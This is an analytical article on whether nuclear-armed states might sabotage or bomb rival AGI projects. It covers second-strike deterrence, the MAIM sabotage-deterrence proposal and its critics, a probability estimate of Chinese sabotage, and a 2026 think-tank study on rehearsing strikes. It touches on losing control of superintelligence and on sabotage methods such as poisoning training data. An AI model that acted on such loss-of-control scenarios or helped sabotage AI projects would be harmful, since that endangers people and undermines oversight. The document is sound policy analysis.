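# Preventive attacks on rival AGI projects and the fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

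## Nuclear retaliation, preventive attack and the AI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Some strategists expect that a nuclear-armed state, seeing a rival close to either, might sabotage or bomb the rival's project before it finishes. The usual reason given is that such AI might help the rival find, disable or shoot down the state's nuclear weapons, which keep stronger countries from dictating terms to it. Other writers want to organise the expectation of sabotage into a system of deterrence. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, with Russia as the third state that has a large arsenal and a reason to worry.

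### Why a second strike matters

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered an attack. It is secure if enough weapons would survive any first attack to do damage that no attacker would accept. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit secure second strikes with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because each could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other. Since deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive, the United States spreads its arsenal across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines that can hide in the ocean for long periods.

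The political scientist James Fearon explains in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so safety depended on soldiers, tanks and the economy behind them. Nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion by anyone. But this protection has limits. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake for a nuclear threat to be believable.

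Suppose a state believes that in three years a rival's AI project will enable the rival to launch a disarming strike, an attack that destroys or disables the state's nuclear forces so that it cannot retaliate. If the state attacks the project now, its deterrent still works and gives the rival reason to hesitate before hitting back. In three years, the state may have lost that protection. The rival may promise never to exploit its advantage, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, and it can make a declining state prefer to fight now. The rival could exploit its advantage without firing a weapon. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country that alone had usable nuclear weapons could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

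Doubt about a country's ability to launch a second strike can also be dangerous in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will shoot first. Fearon thinks this danger is more likely than a leader calmly planning a disarming strike because new technology has improved the odds of success.

### Preventive, pre-emptive and disarming attacks

*Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) separates two motives that politicians often confuse. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy strike is imminent and wants to hit first. In a preventive attack, the danger is further off, and the state wants to fight before the balance of power gets worse. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and arguably the only unambiguous case of a pre-emptive war in the preceding century. Preventive wars are more common. German leaders in 1914 believed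 that industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to beat, so they preferred to fight that year. They had overestimated Russia's growth, but this did not make them less willing to go to war.

International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one. A leader considering pre-emption must judge from intelligence whether an enemy with known forces is about to attack, while a leader considering prevention must forecast what a rival will be able to do years from now. *Striking First* notes that a leader can have reason to attack preventively without being sure the rival means harm, if the rival might attack and the damage would be too great to risk.

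An attack on an unfinished AI project is nearly always preventive rather than preemptive, since the project does not yet threaten anyone's missiles. The distinction can be less clear when a danger is distant but there is little time left to prevent it. Israel faced that situation in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The bomb it feared was years away, but it would soon be too late to stop it. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work, could create the same situation if it widened a small lead within months.

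How much an attack must destroy depends on its target. Against a state that already has nuclear weapons, an attack on the arsenal would have to destroy all of them, which *Striking First* treats as a minimum requirement "under any but the most desperate circumstances". An attack on an AI project can succeed with much less destruction, because the attacker may only want a long enough delay. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists the possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. The means range from manipulating software to covert sabotage, assassination and missile strikes. One can rank such measures by severity on a sabotage ladder, with spying on the bottom rung. But even an attack that destroyed every data centre would leave the rival's nuclear forces intact, so the attacker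 would still be exposed to nuclear retaliation.

A state that got to AGI first might also strike, to keep others from catching up, although the attacker is usually expected to be a state that is behind and afraid. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, judge war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

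### The nuclear and AI balance in late 2026

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated for 2026) estimates the three arsenals at the beginning of 2026 as follows.

| | Deployed strategic warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,670 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

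Deployed strategic warheads are those on long-range missiles or at heavy bomber bases. The stockpile also includes warheads the military holds in storage. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, and estimates differ. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, was one of the better sources of data until it expired in February 2026.

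China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. If it passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most Chinese warheads are stored apart from their launchers, though this may be changing slightly. Kristensen and Korda cite an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. They interpret the small deployments of warheads and an early-warning system now in development as an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

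As a rough illustration, suppose each deployed warhead had a 5 per cent chance of surviving a first attack, independently of the others. On average, fewer than two of China's 34 would survive, compared with about 90 of Russia's 1,796, and there would be about a one-in-six chance that China had none left. China's stored warheads would help only if they also survived and then reached their launchers.

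In practice, however, warheads do not survive independently of one another. One missile or submarine may carry several, and all of them depend on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order and carry out a nuclear strike. A failure there could disable a large arsenal as thoroughly as a small one. Much of the worry about AI concerns such shared failures, so Russia's large arsenal gives Moscow less reassurance than its size suggests.

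The order is different in AI, where American companies lead. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are close behind. In *Sharper* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven producers of advanced systems in China, although American export controls have left them short of computing power. China's leading models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair proxy for how far China trails. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

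The figure depends on the test used. A calculation in the discussion of *How far behind are open models* matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, with some American models five months older and others eight or nine months older. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which a rival's intelligence service would want to know about.

China and Russia are the two states with most reason to fear American AI. China has a limited nuclear deterrent but can hope to respond to American AI with its own within months. Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, but it has no developer near the frontier and little AI beyond what it can download or steal.

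### What a leader would have to believe before attacking

A leader who ordered an attack on a rival's AI project after thinking it through would have to hold six beliefs together:

1. The rival's AI could take away the state's nuclear deterrent or subjugate the state in some other way.
2. This will happen soon.
3. An attack can find the project and stop it.
4. The delay is worth having.
5. The reprisal is bearable.
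6. Nothing safer would do.

Later sections test these links with different kinds of evidence, from formal models and technical assessments to the historical record and crisis exercises.

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the six beliefs would be only 26 per cent sure of all of them, if the beliefs were independent. This probably overstates how much doubt would deter an attack, because the beliefs support one another. A leader convinced that subjugation is coming will accept a worse reprisal and a shorter delay to the rival project, and may act on odds that would look absurd in any other setting.

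Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI and that could threaten a rival: irresistible offensive and cyber power, near-perfect defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Only some of these directly affect the nuclear deterrent, and whether AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear state is in dispute; Fearon thinks it very unlikely. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not always work. Yet the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe, as Mueller insists and as German leaders showed in 1914.

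*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a similar chain of premises for China. The first is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning that either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. China has little reason to fear this if its models stay nearly as good as American ones, and a lag of four months is not obviously frightening unless automated research is about to lengthen it.

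Contributors to the same 2025 volume disagree about when AGI will arrive. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need several more years to absorb it. Miles Brundage forecast AI capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which progress during 2026 has made more plausible. Beijing may not be planning around AGI at all. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers are aiming at wide use of AI rather than AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is still far less central there than in Silicon Valley. A government that does not expect AGI soon, or does not think it decisive, has no reason to start a war over it.

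A preventive attack also has to work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises this objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to strike, so a cautious leader in particular will always be able to find a reason to wait another month.

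Suppose an attack does delay the leading project by a year. With China four months behind, delaying every American developer by a year would put China ahead, but delaying only one company would mostly help its American competitors. Wrecking the American laboratories would also deprive China of work it can copy. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, letting Americans do the expensive pioneering while its spies collect the results, and CNAS describes Chinese developers extracting capabilities from American models without permission. Because the delay would be temporary, the attacker would need a use for the time, such as catching up, repairing its deterrent or negotiating from a better position.

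The reprisal is harder to judge, because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons and would have to decide whether an attack on data centres justified using them. If the credibility of a nuclear threat depends on the stakes, as Goldstein and Salib argue, then threatening nuclear retaliation is much less credible against a hidden cyberattack that delays a company by three months than against a missile salvo on American or Chinese soil. Mueller also notes that a state can hardly punish an attacker it cannot identify. An attacker might therefore prefer less severe attacks, which bring a milder reprisal but probably also a shorter delay.

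Even a leader persuaded of all this has to compare attack with the alternatives. Fearon expects a worried state to find many ways to preserve its deterrent, including decoys, stricter isolation of command systems from outside networks, and weapons that are not delivered by missile. Goldstein and Salib discuss two other remedies, spreading launch authority among more people and installing "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, but warn that both would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary develops, regardless of who wins the race.

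## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They advise governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, to stay competitive in AI themselves, and to stop any one state from using superintelligence to dominate the rest. To prevent such domination, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state would hold back because it would expect rivals to disable its leading AI project if it tried to pull far ahead.

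### From fear to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence to disable the rival's project rather than wait to find out whether the rival can control the AI. The state's survival is at risk in both cases. If the rival keeps control, it will have superhuman scientists and engineers, and may quickly invent weapons that nobody else can counter. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare the possible mismatch to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies.

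The risk of losing control of a superintelligence matters because no promise can remove it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even if Russia believed the promise, it would have to worry that the Americans might make a mistake and lose control of it.

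Hendrycks and Khoja think automated AI research is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist the leader's demands by force. They point out that most frontier AI companies plan to automate their research, and argue that governments can hardly stake national security on the hope that the companies are wrong about where that automation will lead.

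The original paper's sabotage ladder runs roughly as follows:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade it, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that feed them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

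The proposal treats bombing as probably unnecessary. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) extends the escalation ladder to assassinating leading researchers and, at the top, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He expects China's willingness to act to fall steeply with each rung. Conventional missile strikes pose a particular problem for China because Washington apparently could not tell whether an incoming long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead.

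Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that the victim of a cyberattack could recognise it as a warning about its AI project, not the start of a war. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. To give rivals less reason to attack out of ignorance, they would also make their projects more transparent, and eventually verify one another's claims by checking where advanced chips are and letting AI systems help to inspect data centres.

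### A forecast and a piece of advice

The paper forecasts what states will do, maintaining that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and also advises governments to make the arrangement more orderly and durable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the forecast with the advice, and a defender of the paper, commenting beneath their article, concedes that it could have been clearer. The defender says the forecast rests on the fact that large AI projects currently need huge concentrations of computing power, which a capable state can watch and cripple. The advice, in this reading, is to preserve that vulnerability if circumstances change, for example by agreeing to keep computing power centralised or by threatening anyone who starts a large underground data centre.

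Wildeford and Delaney sketch how the United States might accept the forecast but reject the advice. It could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI industry and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines (actions that a state says or implies it will answer with force). The strategy would also leave open the possibility of an American victory, which MAIM would give up.

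Delaney's IAPS essay describes the outcomes on which the choice depends. If sabotage leads to nuclear war, the result could be worse than anything an unchecked American project would do. If it leads to a negotiated slowdown, researchers get more time to work out how to control superintelligence, and the United States and China share the future that follows. If China never acts, the United States races ahead alone. People who agree completely about what China will do could still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Someone who thinks control is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone whose main fear is nuclear winter would not.

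Delaney suggests that an American government that favoured MAIM should build its data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A government that preferred to race should harden its data centres and learn to train models across many sites. The MAIM approach is in some tension with the MAIM paper's own aim of keeping dangerous AI from spreading. If Chinese intelligence can watch a laboratory, it can probably also steal a model, which may then spread beyond China. The commenter who defends MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article says theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Narrowing the gap helps with the balance of power, but it does not keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

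### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which both superpowers had secure second strikes. The resemblance is loose.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| What the other side threatens | Devastation afterwards | Disabling the project beforehand |
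| What triggers the response | An attack that has happened or is under way | A judgement about what a project will become |
| What must stay protected | Enough nuclear weapons to retaliate | The means of reaching the rival's project |
| What must stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, good warning, clear attribution, and the ability to retaliate successfully after a first strike. They find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by these conditions. They argue that it needs no retaliation, because a rival disables the project before being harmed by it, and no attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back regardless of who carries it out.

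The reply answers some items on the list, since a state that sabotages first does not need forces that can survive an attack. But prevention needs good warning and clear red lines even more than retaliation does, because a government considering sabotage has to guess what an unfinished project will be able to do, rather than respond to an attack that has plainly happened.

The point about attribution also conflicts with another part of the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower rungs of the ladder to signal that they are worried and prepared to go further. Covert sabotage can delay a project without being attributed, but it can hardly communicate a red line, because the engineers may mistake a failed training run for a bug or, if they do suspect sabotage, blame the wrong country.

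Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raises a deeper objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM institutionalises first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this description but compare MAIM instead to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Unlike the United States and China, however, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

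### Knowing when to act

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM requires states to observe one another's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than its proponents admit. Developers might conceal data centres or spread training across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that even work done in the open may be hard for a rival to interpret. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry that a state with poor intelligence about its rivals would attack too early.

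Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry these dangers, with or without MAIM. They also note that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. These points answer only part of the objection. A frightened, ill-informed state might attack without any such doctrine, but one that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects, and has prepared the means, is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing. The heat from a data centre shows that its chips are busy, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. To find that out, a rival needs access to the laboratory itself, which better security would take away.

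Transparency would help more, but a developer has to agree to it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to agree. If they are right, the system would be least safe at the start, when governments had begun to make threats but had not yet opened their laboratories.

The red line is also unclear. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem," in which a country can approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research can serve as the red line, and that deterrence does not need a precise one anyway. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney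 gives a similar example from Europe. Russia does not know exactly which jet or drone incursions would lead a NATO country to shoot the aircraft down, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if incursions never had consequences.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague threats can deter, but their examples are easier cases than AI. When a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, both sides know that something has happened, and they disagree at most about how serious it is. With AI research, one side may not know that anything has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves rule out "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little to shape anyone's expectations.

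Their preferred threshold, fully automated AI research, at least describes an activity. In late 2026 no laboratory is known to have crossed it, but the leading ones are getting closer fast. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models complete about half of a set of hard tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It also reported that the equivalent figure for its mainly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, in about nine months models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month (some 160 hours). Succeeding half the time at well-defined tasks is still a long way from running a research programme. But the move to full automation looks a lot like salami slicing, with people checking a little less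 each quarter and no day on which a foreign intelligence service could say that the threshold had been crossed.

A state might also have little time to respond to a rival's project. David Abecassis, another critic of the paper, argues that automated research could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that if the time proves too short, states can agree on earlier red lines. Months may be enough for a single decision, but escalating in stages takes longer. Suppose a rival needed six months to turn automated research into a decisive advantage, and the watching state needed three of them to become confident that the research had begun. That would leave three months to attempt covert sabotage, judge its effect, issue warnings, negotiate and decide whether to use missiles, so the watching state might well skip some of these steps.

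Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all doubt that leaders would recognise the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need no special theory of AI to spy on a rival's laboratories, and that military hackers routinely prepare ways into foreign data centres. This is convincing for spying and preparing cyberattacks, but it gives little reason to think that a president or a party leader would see enough danger to order an attack that could start a war. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms so far: American officials assume they can stay ahead, and Chinese experts, by most accounts, do not see a grave strategic disadvantage approaching.

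Attitudes to bombing data centres could also change. Wildeford and Delaney observed that training AI is a normal business activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drones later damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, in March 2026, and Iran's state media justified the attack on one of them, in Bahrain, by its support for American military and intelligence operations. The attacks weaken the idea of a taboo only somewhat, because Iran was already at war, was answering an American operation, and attacked computers that it said were helping its enemy to fight. They do not show that a state at peace would bomb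 a data centre for fear of what its models might become.

### What the threat costs the target

Rehman and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if every state had full knowledge of its rivals' projects. A state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives in to the threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it is unclear why it would give in.

Let V be the value of succeeding, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C whatever the state loses by trying and failing, beyond the project itself. Carrying on is worth (1 − p)V − pC on average, and giving up is worth zero, so the threat deters only if pC is greater than (1 − p)V. If C is zero, a state should carry on whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. If sabotage works half the time, C has to exceed V for the threat to deter. If it works nine times in ten, C has to exceed only a ninth of V.

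Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might switch to less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. These effects are real, but most of them only slow the rival down or reveal its intentions, which falls short of the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

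Their point about tying threats to the riskiest methods is a better answer. A state that gave up fully automated research could keep its data centres, chatbots and ordinary research, while one that refused and suffered sabotage could lose many of those too. In the algebra, C is then large, and giving up is worth more than zero. Rehman and colleagues' objection is sound against a demand to abandon advanced AI altogether, but much weaker against a demand to refrain from one way of developing it. The narrower demand, though, brings back the problem of the red line, since the saboteur must be able to tell permitted research from forbidden research.

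Much also depends on p, which nobody knows. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI projects as relatively easy to sabotage, while *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how long an attack would delay a project based on the share of computing power destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the supply chain, and whether the strikes continue.

Sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as warning that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear reply. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as evidence that ambiguity works. But if an ambiguous threat protects the American power grid from Chinese hackers, it may also protect American data centres, which would make the threat of sabotage less credible. The commenter who defends MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that a state could escape it by threatening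 all-out retaliation, and calls this plausible though destabilising. The critics are more convincing on this point, at least about the more severe forms of sabotage. Covert cyber operations are probably harder to deter, since states already carry them out against one another.

The gravest danger Rehman and colleagues describe is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near-paranoid attention and misreads it. Mazarr adds that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to hurry, because whoever reaches superintelligence before an attack may be able to prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race rather than their proposal. They suggest that declared escalation ladders and inspections would make a clumsy or premature attack less likely. They also suggest that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might go straight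 to war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

Whether governments should adopt MAIM depends on whether states will attack threatening AI projects anyway. If they will, an agreed procedure is better than none, and MAIM's rules could save lives. If they will not, adopting the doctrine would create a new reason for war. Mazarr's account of current thinking in Washington and Beijing favours the critics for now, though a sudden advance towards automated research could change that.

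### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is one of the few participants to put numbers on the forecast. The IAPS essay considers an American lead and breaks the argument into three premises:

- China expects the United States to disempower it almost completely if America alone develops superintelligence: 70 per cent.
- Given that expectation, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months: 60 per cent.
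- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60 per cent.

Delaney gives reasons on both sides. China can probably follow American progress closely, but it may not foresee the consequences, and its experts tend to be more sceptical that today's kind of model leads to superintelligence. China would not trust America to respect its sovereignty, but it would fear escalation and might hope to copy American advances instead. The American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but politicians may find it humiliating to yield. Washington may also not believe the threat, because Beijing has a history of issuing final warnings and not acting on them.

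Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney does not state the chances of the other outcomes, but they can be calculated from the same figures.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and America refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
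| China causes the delay and America backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Sabotage by China would have a 25 per cent chance of securing restraint and a 17 per cent chance of leading to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed country that will not yield. Some of those confrontations would stay limited, but that is still a large risk to take for the chance of restraint.

Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that AI development slows by at least six months. But the essay's second premise already includes a six-month delay, so by its own definitions the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States later backs down. The 25 per cent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then gives up developing superintelligence alone.

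Modest changes to the premises change the result considerably. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. The 70 per cent for China's expectations assumes that Chinese awareness will grow over the next few years. A reader who gives more weight to Beijing's present focus on applications might put it at 40 per cent, which would lower the result to 14 per cent. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun. Raising the chance that China acts to 80 per cent in that case gives a result of 34 per cent. This assumes that American willingness to yield would stay the same, but it might change during a war.

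The essay calls the premises "largely independent" but also says that China is less likely to act if it expects America to escalate. Multiplying the figures is still valid, because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, and such conditional probabilities can be multiplied even when the events are connected. The connection matters if one reads the last figure, 60 per cent, as the chance that America is inclined to yield in general, not just if the earlier premises are true.

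Suppose that reading is right, and that China can tell whether America would yield or fight. If China acts 80 per cent of the time against an America that would yield and 30 per cent of the time against one that would fight, it still acts 60 per cent of the time overall, as in Delaney's estimate. But the chance that sabotage succeeds rises from 25 to 34 per cent, and the chance of a confrontation falls from 17 to 8 per cent.

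China could also be more likely to act against the American government that is less likely to yield, because a government determined to win the race is both the most frightening to China and the least likely to yield. If China acted 90 per cent of the time against that government and 40 per cent of the time against a more flexible one, it would still act 60 per cent of the time overall, but the chance of success would be 17 per cent and the chance of a confrontation 25 per cent. The three headline figures are the same in both examples, so they cannot be used to tell whether MAIM would be more likely to produce a bargain or a crisis. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine such interactions between the United States and China.

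The estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM is mainly meant to produce, in which America expects sabotage and chooses not to race. China would then have no need to attack, and deterrence would have worked. Delaney recognises that America might make this choice, but the premise counts only cases in which Chinese attacks actually cause a six-month delay. The 25 per cent is therefore best read as a rough guess at the chance of successful coercion by sabotage, not the chance that the threat would deter.

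### Rehearsing an attack on China

In most of this debate, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur. In the CNAS study of August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers what Washington should do if China were instead about to reach AGI first, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough. He recommends that Washington rehearse such a crisis, to work out at what point it might step in against the Chinese project and by what means. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing.

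The possible interventions include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as suggesting that the lagging state could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considers strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has finished it. Conventional bombs could destroy them, but Stokes warns that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes*, quotes the study as calling this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

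At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. That question is sensible and concerns the weakest part of MAIM. But Stokes wants to rehearse stopping China from reaching "AGI", a less sensible threshold because it is the kind of red line that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too vague to deter anyone. An exercise might at least force officials to choose a threshold they could observe.

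Many headlines presented a recommendation to study and rehearse attacks as a call to carry them out. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, is one example. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, criticised the substance of the proposal. He warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers and called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future.

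Chinese media repeated the accusation of recklessness. The news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) put it in the headline of an article objecting that Stokes had treated a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. A version on the overseas Chinese site Huaqiao (华侨网, 2026) acknowledges that a think-tank report is not American policy, but argues that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition does not justify war. The video outlet Kankan News (看看新闻, 2026) interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline attributing the talk of attack to the United States' anxiety about losing its lead.

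These reactions come from journalists and one researcher, so they are weak evidence of what China's leaders or military planners thought of the study. A declared sabotage ladder is supposed to work as a warning about a particular kind of AI research, but these commentators all took the idea of strikes as a threat against China's data centres in general. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which could help the two governments explain themselves better.

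## Nuclear disarmament or wider domination as the motive

The case for MAIM treats any large AI lead as a reason to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a narrower reason as the clearest one for war over superintelligence: it would undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. They argue that without this ability, superintelligence would not give its owner a decisive military advantage. Whether a state is defending its second strike or its rank in the world would affect when it attacked and what assurances it would accept.

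### Five losses a state might fight to avoid

The narrow fear is that a state will lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That fear has no basis while the ability is secure, although a government may doubt its own forces even when they are sound.

Conventional military inferiority would hurt even a state with a perfect nuclear deterrent. Goldstein and Salib expect a state that alone had AGI to start proxy wars with impunity, because nuclear powers by convention neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in such wars. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. There might then be many more wars without much more risk of all-out nuclear war. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, also expects the gains to be marginal. Drones helped Azerbaijan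 conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first army to exploit AGI might take disputed territory in the same way.

Nuclear weapons give even less protection against economic and political subordination. North Korea's weapons protect it from invasion, but the country is still poor. A country that fell far behind in AI might have to buy its technology from the leader and follow the leader's rules, and no one would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over that.

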